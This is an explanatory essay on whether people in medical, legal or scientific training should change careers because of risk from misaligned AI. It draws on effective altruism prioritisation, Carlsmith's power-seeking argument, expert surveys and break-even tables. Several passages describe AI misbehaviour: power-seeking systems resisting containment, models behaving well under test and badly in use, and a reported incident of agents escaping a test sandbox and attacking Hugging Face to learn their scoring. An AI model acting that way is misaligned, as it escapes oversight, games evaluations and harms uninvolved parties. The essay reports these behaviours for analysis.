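# Leaving a professional training because of AI risk: how a view of global priorities becomes a career decision

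## The decision and the ideas behind it

Training for a profession such as medicine takes a decade or more, and a person's view of the world can change a lot in that time. Some students and young professionals have concluded, partway through training in medicine, law or an unrelated science, that no problem matters more than AI risk, the risk of a worldwide catastrophe from AI systems that pursue aims their makers and users did not intend (misaligned AI). They worry mainly about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A student who reaches this view can finish the training, pause it, transfer to another course or leave.

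A medical student in Berlin published a defence of medical school as a possible way to do a great deal of good. The student later added a note withdrawing the recommendation, arguing that the risk from misaligned superintelligent AI now outweighed other priorities, and announced a plan to transfer out.

How much time is at stake depends on the country and the profession. The table gives usual full-time lengths; individual routes vary.

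| | United Kingdom | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical degree | 5–6 years | 4 years of college, then 4 of medical school | about 6 years |
| Training after the medical degree | 2 foundation years, then 3 (general practice) to about 8 | 3–7 years of residency | about 5–6 years |
| Law, up to qualification | 3-year degree, then 2 years of qualifying work (solicitor, England and Wales) | 4 years of college, then 3 of law school | about 5 years of study, then 2 of practical training |
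| Doctorate | 3–4 years | about 5–7 years after college | about 3–5 years after a master's |

Training takes about ten years from the start of university for a British family doctor and about fifteen for an American neurosurgeon. Junior doctors earn a salary during specialist training, while medical students mostly pay or borrow, so a person who stops at 27 with a licence is in a very different position from one who stops at 22 without a degree.

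### Doing the most good with a working life

These students mostly come to their view through effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members use evidence and argument to try to find how to do the most good with a given amount of money or working time. For example, a doctor might accept that her clinic helps patients but ask whether the same hours would help more people elsewhere. The movement's main source of career advice is 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that offers free guides and one-to-one advice. Much of the vocabulary below comes from it.

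Cause prioritisation means ranking problems by how much good an extra unit of work on each would do. Nobody can measure that directly. In 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, it is the product of three quantities:

good done per extra person = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ increase in resources) × (increase in resources ÷ extra person)

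The three factors are defined so that, when they are multiplied, the inner terms cancel and leave the good done by one more person. The first is scale, or how much better the world would be without the problem. Cancer accounts for about 8 per cent of the world's ill health and malaria for 2.7 per cent, so cancer has the larger scale. The second is tractability, which 80,000 Hours calls solvability and which measures how much of the problem would go away if people doubled their efforts. Ageing lies behind almost two thirds of ill health and few institutes study its causes, but many scientists think it is very hard to do anything about it. The third is neglectedness, which matters because one more person is a bigger proportional addition to a small field than to a large one. Mass immunisation of children works extremely well, but governments and large foundations already pursue it, so a newcomer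 probably adds less there than the success of vaccines would suggest.

80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, on which two extra points mean ten times as much, and adds the scores. It says it is reasonably confident in a ranking only when two problems are at least four points apart, a hundredfold difference. Some scores imply a 10,000-fold difference between problems, but 80,000 Hours does not believe the true differences are that large.

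Narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones in rankings of global priorities, an acknowledged weakness that bears directly on a medical student's decision. "Combating malaria" scores better than "global health" simply because malaria is a promising part of the whole. Similarly, comparing "medicine" with "AI risk" sets the average of a whole profession's opportunities against a problem that people picked out for its promise. A fairer comparison would set AI risk against the best thing a person with medical training could do.

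The rule for handling uncertainty is expected value, which multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. 80,000 Hours' *Can one person make a difference?* treats a 90 per cent chance of helping 100 people as roughly equal to the certainty of helping 90. By the same rule, a researcher with a one-in-ten chance of producing a vaccine that ends malaria matches a bednet programme that is certain to cut malaria by a tenth. A cautious person may still prefer the bednets. The equivalence matters a good deal in the case of AI, where any one person's chance of changing the outcome is small and the outcome is enormous.

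Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if a person takes a job and what would have happened otherwise. Medical schools have a limited number of places, so a new student mostly displaces another applicant and hardly changes the number of doctors. The student's contribution is any skill they have beyond that applicant's. Famous doctors also get less credit by this measure, though some still get a lot. David Nalin, an American physiologist, showed that cholera patients could drink a solution of sugar and salt instead of receiving it through a drip or feeding tube. Someone else would have discovered this eventually. 80,000 Hours guesses that he brought the treatment forward by five months. At about 1.25 million lives a year, that amounts to some 500,000 lives saved, though this estimate changes in proportion to the guessed number of months.

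Career capital is whatever puts a person in a better position to do good later. 80,000 Hours' *Career capital* divides it into skills, connections, credentials, character and "runway", the length of time someone could live comfortably without an income. A law degree is a credential, since it shows employers what its holder can do. Training builds career capital, but its value depends on how long the person has left to use it. 80,000 Hours gives the example of someone with only five years left to work, who spends one year training and is 30 per cent more productive for the other four. That person does 5.2 years' worth of work, compared with 5 without the training. Over a forty-year career, the same training would yield 50.7 years' worth of work, compared with 40 without it.

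The guide also gives the cautionary example of a woman who went on from a master's in psychology to a doctorate despite her doubts. She left academia as soon as she finished and found that the degree helped her little in the jobs she wanted. By contrast, a nurse with eight years' experience moved into pandemic policy through a fellowship for people entering technology policy. These are individual stories from an organisation that encourages people to reconsider their careers, so they show that such things happen but not how often.

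Personal fit is how well a given person would do in a job compared with others who might do it. A student with steady hands and no patience for mathematics might make an excellent surgeon but a poor machine-learning researcher. Differences in performance can be large. 80,000 Hours' *How to find the right career for you* cites a study of leaders across a range of fields in which the top tenth of performers made about half of all the contributions, and the bottom half about 15 per cent. In its framework for comparing problems, 80,000 Hours lets the gap between a bad fit and an exceptional one count for up to four points, which is a factor of a hundred. It starts to trust a ranking of problems when they differ by that same factor, so on its own scale a very good fit can cancel out a clear difference between causes. But fit is hard to predict. Even the best selection methods employers use correlate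 only about 0.4 with later performance, where 1 would be perfect prediction.

### From donating a salary to working on AI

The advice that effective altruists gave to students began with the cost of saving lives, not with AI. As a student at Oxford, Benjamin Todd heard the philosopher Toby Ord go through studies that compared this cost across countries. In 80,000 Hours' *Why read this guide?*, Todd writes that Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence regards a medicine as good value at £20,000 to £30,000 per extra year of healthy life, while the cheapest programmes in poor countries deliver such a year for about £10 to £20. Todd reasoned that if organisations differed that much, the choice of where to work mattered far more than people supposed. He also saw that someone could help less directly, by going into finance and donating twice a charity worker's salary, which would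 pay for two workers. Effective altruists use the term "earning to give" for taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the income.

Todd and William MacAskill, then a doctoral student in philosophy, presented some of these ideas in a lecture in February 2011. Five of the roughly thirty people in the audience decided to change their plans completely, and several asked them to start an organisation. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *80,000 Hours*, they founded it that July as High Impact Careers and gave it its current name about a year later. The new name is the number of hours in a career of 40 years, at 50 weeks a year and 40 hours a week. The organisation traces the name to a paper by MacAskill on replaceability, the question of who would do a job if a given person did not.

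Early effective altruist career advice gave students of medicine and law a reason to stay in training. *In which career can you make the most difference?*, an early career ranking from 80,000 Hours, named both professions as options for earning to give, alongside high-end finance, consulting and technology start-ups. An account from the University of Virginia describes the archetypal early effective altruist as an investment banker or technology executive who gave away large sums.

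By 2015 this had changed. That July, 80,000 Hours (2015) reported a straw poll of four of its staff on what share of altruistic graduates from good universities, if open to any career, should aim to earn to give in the long term. Their answers ranged from 10 to 20 per cent. The sample was small, but the reasons behind the answers carry more weight. EA organisations were reporting a greater shortage of talented people than of money. Good Ventures, a foundation with several billion dollars, planned to spend most of it over the following decades. Research on the responsible development of AI, very obscure a couple of years earlier, had gained donors such as Elon Musk and the foundation Open Philanthropy.

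The same post added two qualifications. Someone who thought global poverty was the most important cause and cash transfers were among the best remedies should expect more people to earn to give, because cash transfers can absorb a great deal of money. The shortage of people relative to funds might also be temporary. The worth of a doctor's donations therefore depended on which problem the donor ranked highest and on what that field was short of at the time.

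AI has been the top-ranked problem at 80,000 Hours since 2016, when a program from the AI company DeepMind beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go, sooner than many had expected. Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations* records that year's scores, which rated risks from AI over a thousand times more promising than health in developing countries, the lowest of the ten areas listed. What 80,000 Hours says about its own scores gave readers good reason not to take them literally, but a literal reading would make one day's work on AI worth nearly three years' work on tropical disease. Even with that caveat, a medical student who had chosen medicine to help the poorest patients now found that cause at the bottom of the movement's best-known list.

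80,000 Hours presented its core advice as a career guide from 2016 to 2019. It later relaunched the guide with substantially different recommendations on career capital and, after the collapse of FTX, more emphasis on avoiding harm. FTX was the cryptocurrency exchange of Sam Bankman-Fried, who had been the most prominent example of earning to give. In early 2025 the organisation shifted its strategy further towards AI. Over 3,000 people have told 80,000 Hours that they changed their career plans significantly because of it.

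### What a change of career depends on

Accepting every idea so far does not give a student enough reason to leave medical school. First, the ranking has to be right, which requires that catastrophe from misaligned AI is likely enough and bad enough, and that extra work can reduce the danger. The ranking also has to apply to this particular student. Scores for problems estimate what a typical additional worker would achieve, and a gifted clinician who dislikes computers may achieve less than that in AI.

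The student needs enough time to finish training and enough afterwards to use it. On the arithmetic above, someone with five useful years left, four of them in medical school, would have to do five ordinary years' worth of good in the final year for the training to be worth finishing. With thirty useful years left, even a moderate improvement would easily justify the same four years of training.

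A student who leaves gives up what finishing would still bring, including the licence, the income and a profession to fall back on. The years and fees already spent are gone either way, and 80,000 Hours warns that people are biased towards carrying on with what they have done before (the sunk cost fallacy). Finishing can be well worth it when six months of training remain, but much less so when six years remain. That difference alone could reasonably lead two students with identical views about AI to opposite decisions.

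Finally, there has to be useful work to move to. Replaceability, which greatly lowered the estimate of what a new doctor adds, applies here too. If a job in AI safety has several strong applicants, the former medical student who gets it adds only the difference between her work and the next candidate's.

A student who was 80 per cent sure of each of the five conditions, and treated them as independent, would be only about 33 per cent sure that all of them held. Confidence about AI risk is therefore not enough for confidence about the career decision. Leaving could still be justified in terms of expected value, because a one-in-three chance of a very large gain can outweigh a certain but modest loss.

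The conditions also differ in how easily a student can check them. 80,000 Hours recommends a series of progressively longer tests before any commitment of months or years, starting with a few hours of reading and some conversations with people in the field, and building up to a project of one to four weeks. It has often found that people's most important uncertainties at this stage are practical, such as whether they would get the job if they applied. A medical student can find out something about her chances of getting such a job within a term, without giving up her place.

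## Why misaligned AI might outrank every other problem

No trial project can settle whether misaligned AI matters more than malaria, cancer or nuclear war. A student has to judge that claim by argument and by other people's estimates. The argument has five premises:

1. People may build superintelligence soon.
2. The systems they build may be misaligned.
3. Misaligned systems could kill everyone or take control away from humanity for good.
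4. Extra work can make this less likely.
5. Few people do that work, so one more makes a noticeable difference.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave the best-known early statement of the danger in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He described machines that improve themselves until they far exceed human intelligence, possibly within months or even days. He also argued that a machine with almost any level of intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal. Greater intelligence would not make a program built to lose at chess start trying to win, nor would it make a superintelligence start caring about people.

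In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) broke the worry into six steps and gave each a probability. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion, and that can make plans and understand what power would let them do. He defined an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. The table multiplies his probabilities together. It merges his last two steps into one row, with a probability derived from his overall estimate.

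| Step, by 2070 | Chance, if the earlier steps hold | Chance that everything so far holds |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would seek power once in use are much easier to build than safe ones, and still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some of them do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
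| They permanently disempower nearly all humans, and this is an existential catastrophe | just under 40% | about 5% |

In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10 per cent.

Money, computing capacity and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so a capable AI planner has reason to seek these forms of power whatever it is trying to do. Such a system would keep working against the people trying to contain it, unlike a crashed plane, which does no further damage.

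Developers cannot just pick a safe goal, because training rewards behaviour that scores well and does not directly set what the system ends up aiming at. Shulman and Thornley give an example in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* Researchers trained a program to play a video game that is won by reaching a coin, which was at the far right during training. When they moved the coin, the program kept going right. That mistake is easy to spot, but it would be harder to spot in a system that knew whether it was in training or in real use, a condition listed in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023). Such a system could behave well during testing and badly in real use.

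Carlsmith thinks a system that seeks power might fail to get it. It might steal money, hack into computers, run many copies of itself or pay people to help. But chip factories cost billions of dollars, much of science needs laboratories and time, and the people defending against it will have AI too. Societies also react to accidents, as several did by cutting back on nuclear power. He calls his numbers unstable and admits that he mostly discusses the subject with people who already worry about it. His estimate could also be biased downward, because people hesitate to call any single step nearly certain, and multiplying many cautious probabilities gives a low total.

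Carlsmith says he does not examine what anyone could do to lower the risk, or how such work compares with work on other problems. Someone could therefore accept every number in the table and still have no reason to rank AI first.

### Counting only people now alive

About eight billion people are alive, so work that lowers the chance of AI killing everyone by one in a million saves 8,000 lives in expectation. If 10,000 people together cut the risk by one percentage point, they would save 80 million lives in expectation, and each would contribute that one-in-a-million reduction on average. The last person to join would probably contribute less. The risk reductions and the number of people working on the problem are invented, but they show that the case for prioritising AI risk can work without appealing to future generations, provided the work does reduce the risk by that much.

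Shulman and Thornley make the argument with less arbitrary inputs and address it to governments. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They take their risk estimates mainly from the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the existential risk from AI over the next century at 10 per cent by multiplying a 50 per cent chance that human-level AI arrives by a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe if it does. Combining this with 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for nuclear war gives about 17 per cent for the century. For an American alive today, that means roughly a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

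They then propose a package of measures against all three dangers, costing less than $400 billion over a decade. They suppose that it cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points, though their best guess is 0.5. A 0.1-point cut would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. The US Department of Transportation's lowest figure for the value of preventing one death is $7 million, which makes the benefit $1.27 trillion. Discounted at 7 per cent a year for ten years, it is still worth $646 billion. About 80 per cent of the benefit goes to Americans already alive.

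This is a good argument that the American government spends too little on preventing catastrophes, but a much weaker one that AI outranks global health. If a catastrophe would kill five billion people worldwide, cutting its risk by 0.1 percentage points saves an expected five million lives, which at $400 billion is $80,000 each. A cut of 0.5 points lowers the cost to $16,000 each. If each life saved means forty more years of healthy life, each of those years costs between $400 and $2,000. That is many times the £10 to £20 per year of healthy life for the cheapest programmes in poor countries, the figure that first impressed Benjamin Todd.

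But the package is mostly about pandemics. AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion in costs that Shulman and Thornley itemise. If that $10 billion alone cut the risk by 0.1 points, the price would fall to $2,000 per life, or $50 per year of healthy life. If it cut the risk by 0.5 points, the price would be $10 per year of healthy life, which matches the best health programmes. So for people who count only those now alive, whether AI outranks malaria depends on how much risk a given amount of AI work removes, which nobody has measured.

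The count also covers only deaths, so a future in which AI systems took control but left people alive and comfortable would hardly affect it.

### Adding future generations

Longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are a key moral priority now, greatly increases the estimated value of reducing extinction risk. If humanity lasted another million years at its present size, with people living to about 80, there would be 100 million births a year and 100 trillion future people. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million would then be worth 100 million lives, compared with 8,000 if only people alive today count. Even a cut of one in a billion would be worth 100,000 lives instead of eight.

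Longtermism also changes which disasters matter most. For people now alive, a catastrophe that kills 90 per cent of them is nearly as bad as one that kills everybody, but a longtermist sees a vast difference, because the survivors might recover and have descendants for a million years. This makes the distinction between collapse and extinction in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) important. People live all over the world, and some depend much less than others on modern infrastructure, so a process that destroyed global institutions would need some additional mechanism to kill everyone. Permanent disempowerment could cause the same longtermist loss by a separate route, closing off humanity's future without killing anybody.

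| Conclusion | Does it need longtermism? |
|---|---|
| Governments should spend much more on preventing AI disasters | No |
| Work on AI does more good than the cheapest health programmes | No, if it removes a lot of risk for its cost; otherwise yes |
| Extinction is far worse than a disaster that kills 90 per cent of people | Yes, or some other special value in humanity's survival |
| A one-in-a-billion cut in extinction risk justifies large sacrifices today | Yes, and a willingness to act on tiny probabilities |

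Shulman and Thornley think acting on the longtermist argument would require too much sacrifice for a democracy. A government that took the argument literally would cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for minute reductions in risk. It might build underground colonies whose residents could never leave, so that someone would survive a catastrophe and rebuild. Most citizens would vote against this. Shulman and Thornley instead recommend spending what ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies, plus whatever extra people are willing to pay for the sake of the far future. They expect this to reduce existential risk by almost as much.

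A medical student can devote her career to helping future people even if most people disagree with her. But she should know which of the two arguments she is relying on, because an objection that defeats one may not affect the other.

### Doubts about an intelligence explosion

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) disputes the idea that AI systems will improve themselves until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence, but he rejects the proposed rate of growth after that. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in seven and a half months, grows a thousandfold in under eighteen months, and reaches infinity at eighteen months. Real quantities sometimes grow like this for a while and then level off. In 1960, a well-known model of world population, fitted to the growth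 of the time, predicted an infinite number of people by 2026.

His best evidence is that ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs, and by the 2000s it produced less than one. Computer chips improved at a steady rate from 1971 to 2014, but the research behind them became eighteen times less productive, so the industry had to keep adding people and money. An AI system working on its own design could run into the same difficulty.

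This is a strong objection to Bostrom's fastest scenarios, but a much weaker one to Carlsmith's argument, which requires AI systems only to beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power. Carlsmith also says that he relies less than others on very rapid progress. Even growth too slow to count as an explosion could be very large within the working life of someone who is now 25. By Thorstad's own arithmetic, intelligence that doubled every two years would grow a thousandfold in twenty years.

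AI researchers disagree about explosive growth. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies, who see more of the unreleased systems but also have a stronger incentive to believe in their product.

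Thorstad has also argued, in other work, that effective altruists' estimates of existential risk run well ahead of the evidence, and that high estimates sit badly with the longtermist case in any event. Suppose that humanity faces the same risk *r* of extinction in every century, and that each century it survives has a value *v*. The expected value of the future is then

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + … = *v*(1 − *r*) ÷ *r*

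If the risk stays at 10 per cent a century, the expected value of the future is nine centuries' worth. Removing this century's risk raises it to ten. The gain is exactly one century's worth however large *r* is, because a higher *r* means more risk to remove now but also a shorter future to save. For the expected future to last a million years, the risk would have to fall to about one in 10,000 per century.

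Longtermists reply that the risk will fall, because the present is an unusually dangerous period after which wiser institutions or an aligned superintelligence will keep humanity safe. That may be right, but it is a further assumption. The vast numbers in the longtermist calculation depend on it, though an argument that counts only people now alive does not.

### What researchers and forecasters estimate

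The most frequently cited numbers come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace has led four times since 2016. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, her team gathered the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. The team wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10 per cent replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after the team removed those it had invited by mistake.

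For one question, respondents estimated how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 per cent and the mean 18.3 per cent. A year earlier, as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) notes, the median was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2 per cent, among 1,321 respondents. In the latest round, with three versions of the question pooled, 51 per cent of respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or more.

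Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions for an earlier round of the survey and declined to answer them. He told Scientific American, for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them are written from the outlook of people who already expect doom. Grace says in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the survey's methods are sounder than critics think, and blames misunderstandings for its weaker reputation. The wording of the questions does affect the answers. Researchers in the latest round gave dates 56 years apart for two milestones that sound almost the same, machines that can do every task and the automation of every occupation.

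The estimates also depend on who answers. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience gave a mean of 50.5 per cent on a slightly different question. Selection can also lower the estimates, since people who choose to work in AI may be optimistic about it, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out. And a person can take the risk seriously without ranking it first. Portfolio mentions another study, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words.

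Forecasters who define the outcome more exactly tend to give lower near-term probabilities. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a panel of experts estimated in May and June 2026 how likely AI was to cause the deaths of more than a tenth of the world's people within a five-year period. If AI was still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert's estimate was 0.08 per cent by 2030, 1 per cent by 2050 and 2 per cent by 2100. If AI had matched or overtaken the best humans at mental and physical work by 2030, the estimates were 1, 5 and 10 per cent. The median expert attributed about two thirds of all catastrophic risk to AI in the faster scenario and about 30 per cent in the slower one. These forecasts cover any catastrophe that AI directly causes, whether or not misalignment is the reason.

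Other experts worry about a wide range of AI risks. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 specialists rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if no special effort is made to prevent them, though a catastrophe could be as small as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Five stayed above 10 per cent even with pragmatic precautions: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. A student who works on AI because of this study might reasonably choose a risk other than misalignment.

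The most alarming figures come from people close to the technology. Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within ten years above 10 per cent, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also says at least 10 per cent, a number he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Chivers's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). These people know the systems well, but many of them took up the work because they were already worried about AI.

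None of these estimates is based on past cases, because there haven't been any. The estimates are good enough to rule out treating the risk as negligible, but too imprecise to distinguish a 3 per cent risk from a 15 per cent one. That matters because reducing a risk five times as large can be up to five times as valuable.

In July 2026 an attack by AI agents gave both sides a more concrete case to discuss. During a cybersecurity test, agents built by OpenAI got out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, they found that some 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test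 worked out their scores. This was misalignment in the plain sense of the word, because the agents worked together towards an aim that nobody had intended, at the expense of a company that had no part in the test. It is much weaker evidence for the later steps of Carlsmith's argument. A test of hacking skill encourages hacking, the agents seem to have been after a better score rather than lasting power, and the damage was nowhere near a trillion dollars. Carlsmith expected smaller failures to come first and thought that they might prompt people to fix the underlying problem, but one incident cannot show whether they will.

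### Whether extra work helps

The claim that extra work lowers the risk has the weakest support of any in the argument. A malaria programme can count cases before and after it hands out nets, but nobody can observe the chance of an AI catastrophe falling from 10 per cent to 9.9. When Shulman and Thornley assume a cut of 0.1 percentage points, they ask the reader to imagine a great many worlds like this one and agree that their measures would avert a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. They call this a low bar, and perhaps it is, but whether the measures would clear it is still a judgement.

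Outsiders may add little. Companies and governments badly want to avoid a trillion-dollar accident and will do some of the safety work whether or not any medical student changes career. The developers who most need safety research may also be the least likely to use it. Shulman and Thornley point out that whoever most underestimates the danger is the most likely to release a dangerous system, so a safety technique helps only if careless developers adopt it too. Carlsmith adds that a technique that makes a system slower or more expensive puts careful companies at a disadvantage.

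The same facts can support the opposite conclusion. If competition makes companies careless, researchers can work on making safety less expensive and people in government can work on making it compulsory. People have held back profitable or tempting technologies before, such as human cloning. It seems more likely than not that some of this work helps. How much it helps is a guess, and for anyone who counts only people alive today, whether AI ranks above global health in the arithmetic above depends on that guess.

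The claim that few people do the work is easier to defend, though it becomes less true with each person who moves into the field. In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), 80,000 Hours gave the "fairly limited" amount of work so far as one reason for concentrating on AI. Among the researchers in Grace's latest survey, 72 per cent wanted more AI safety research. 80,000 Hours also acknowledges that because it now does little or no research on careers outside AI, those areas will become more neglected.

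### Tiny probabilities and unknown effects

Some critics accept the numbers but object that the way longtermists use them leads to a problem philosophers call fanaticism. If a one-in-a-billion cut in risk is worth 100,000 lives, then so is a one-in-a-trillion chance of securing a future a thousand times larger. Someone can always describe a larger future, so whoever tells the most extravagant story wins every argument about priorities, however improbable that story is.

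Defenders answer that a 5 or 10 per cent risk is not tiny. That is true of the risk to the world, but the difference one person makes to it could easily be one in a million or less. Yet ignoring small probabilities leads to trouble too. Suppose a dam has a million bolts, each with its own inspector, and each unchecked bolt has a one-in-a-million chance of bringing the dam down. If every inspector treats that chance as zero and stays at home, the dam has about a 63 per cent chance of failing. So a small contribution to a large joint effort seems worth making. It seems much more doubtful that a small chance is worth taking when the only reason is an astronomical imagined benefit, but the argument that counts only present lives doesn't rely on such a benefit.

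A different objection is that nobody can foresee the long-run effects of their actions. A researcher who makes AI systems easier to control may also make them more profitable and so speed up the race to build them. A campaign that slows down careful companies may let careless ones take the lead. Philosophers call this cluelessness, and it applies to doctors as well, since a child who survives malaria will have descendants whose effects on the world no one can predict. Longtermists say that extinction is a special case because we can foresee its long-run effect, which is that there would be no more people. This is a fair defence of preventing extinction as a goal, but it does not show whether a particular job in AI makes extinction more or less likely.

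### A top priority, or the only one

Some longtermists go further and claim that the outcome for AI will determine the outcome for every other long-term cause. If a misaligned superintelligence takes over, they argue, progress on poverty, disease or animal welfare will be lost along with everything else, whereas an aligned one could solve those problems far faster than people can. They conclude that almost everyone who cares about the far future should work on AI.

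The argument shows that any long-term plan should take AI into account, but not that other work is pointless. A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic might come before advanced AI, and would change who builds it, how carefully they build it, and whether anyone is left to build it. Someone unusually well suited to preventing nuclear war could do more for the long-term future that way than as a mediocre AI researcher. Preventing a later AI catastrophe would also not help a child who will die of malaria this year. Thorstad would put poverty, disease and the rise of authoritarian government first, as he explains in *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, an episode of the podcast Into AI Safety.

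Calling AI risk a top priority means that an extra person working on it does about as much good as one working on almost anything else, and perhaps a good deal more. It is enough for this that the risk is several per cent, there is some prospect of lowering it, and too few people work on it. The stronger claim, that AI risk dominates all other problems, means that for nearly everyone even an ordinary job working on it does more good than the best job elsewhere. For that to be true, an extra person must do far more good on AI risk than on other problems, even as more people join.

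Ord's figures alone do not put AI far enough ahead of other problems to settle the ranking. He estimates that AI is about three times as dangerous as engineered pandemics, whereas 80,000 Hours starts to trust its rankings only at a hundredfold difference. The rest of that difference would have to come from neglectedness or tractability, and the estimates for those are even less certain. 80,000 Hours believes that most of the very best ways to do good with a career now involve AI, but it calls its own change of strategy a bet that might not pay off, and it does not think that everyone who wants to maximise their impact should work on AI.

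## From ranking problems to comparing careers

A student can be right that AI risk matters more than any other problem and still do more good by working on something else, because she may have much better opportunities there.

80,000 Hours' *Why the problem you work on is the biggest driver* describes advising someone who was choosing between a senior post in international development policy and a first job in emerging technology policy. The organisation thought this person could contribute about 100 times as much in the senior post, which was also a better fit, so it recommended development over AI. It estimates that moving from global poverty to existential risk multiplies a person's impact by 10 to 100, so a hundredfold difference in contribution cancels even the top of that range.

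Some people can change problems without changing professions. Clíodhna, another person in the article, worked in health policy, learned about AI alignment and moved to the overlap between AI and health. Most people under 30 can also put off choosing a problem while they build career capital. But 80,000 Hours advises anyone considering a big commitment, such as medicine or a specialised doctorate, to think harder about their choice of problem straight away.

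### The Berlin student's formula

The medical student in Berlin put a formula in a footnote to the original defence of medical school:

impact of a career change = importance of the new problem × working time after graduation × leverage

Leverage covers skill, credentials, knowledge and personal fit. The student assumed that importance varies by many more orders of magnitude than the other two factors. At the time, this was an argument for recruiting medical students to effective altruism, since a graduate who switched to an important problem would do a lot of good even if medical school had prepared them inefficiently. But the same assumption makes it easy to conclude that anyone who ranks AI first should leave medicine.

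"Importance" has to mean the good a typical person does by working on the problem for an extra year, not just the problem's size.

Working time varies the least of the three. Four more years of training take up a tenth of a forty-year career, though they would take up a far larger share if AI transforms the world soon. Leverage varies much more. In the study of leaders that 80,000 Hours uses in its advice on fit, the most productive person in a field usually produced about 100 times as much as the least productive. 80,000 Hours thinks it might make sense to act as though problems differed in importance by a factor of about 1,000. So the student's assumption holds across the whole list of problems, but the margin is only about a factor of ten.

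But a medical student is rarely choosing between the top and the bottom of the list. Her best alternative may well be preventing pandemics, and 80,000 Hours often encourages biologists to work on pandemics over AI because they are better suited to pandemic work. By Toby Ord's estimates, AI is about three times as dangerous as engineered pandemics. Ryan Carey, a doctor who moved to AI safety, reckoned that AI risk was more than 30 times as important as biological risk. Leverage can easily vary by a factor of more than 3, and quite possibly by more than 30, so it may matter more than importance in this comparison. Carey still told longtermists already in medical school that they might want to finish if they were well suited to work on biological risk.

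### When switching breaks even

Take Carey's ratio as exactly 30, and suppose the student would have half as much leverage in AI as in biosecurity (work on biological risk) because her training is less relevant. Give her a 10 per cent chance of getting a useful role in AI, and count failure as zero. Compared with staying, the value of switching is

30 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 1.5

She can expect to do one and a half times as much good by switching. If her chance of a useful role is only 5 per cent, the multiple falls to 0.75 and she should stay. The break-even chance is 1 ÷ (30 × 0.5), or just under 7 per cent. The table shows the same calculation for smaller ratios, with her leverage kept at half.

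| Importance of AI compared with biosecurity | 5% chance of a useful role | 10% chance | 25% chance | 50% chance | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 times | 0.75 | 1.5 | 3.75 | 7.5 | 7% |
| 10 times | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 20% |
| 3 times | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 67% |

At a ratio of 3, even a 50 per cent chance of a job in AI is not enough. The real odds of entry therefore matter a great deal, and a later section covers them.

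The calculation also assumes that the student would certainly do useful work on biological risk if she stayed. If she had only an even chance of doing so, every value in the table would double and the break-even chances would halve. At a ratio of 3 she would then need about one chance in three, and above 3 she would still need less than certainty.

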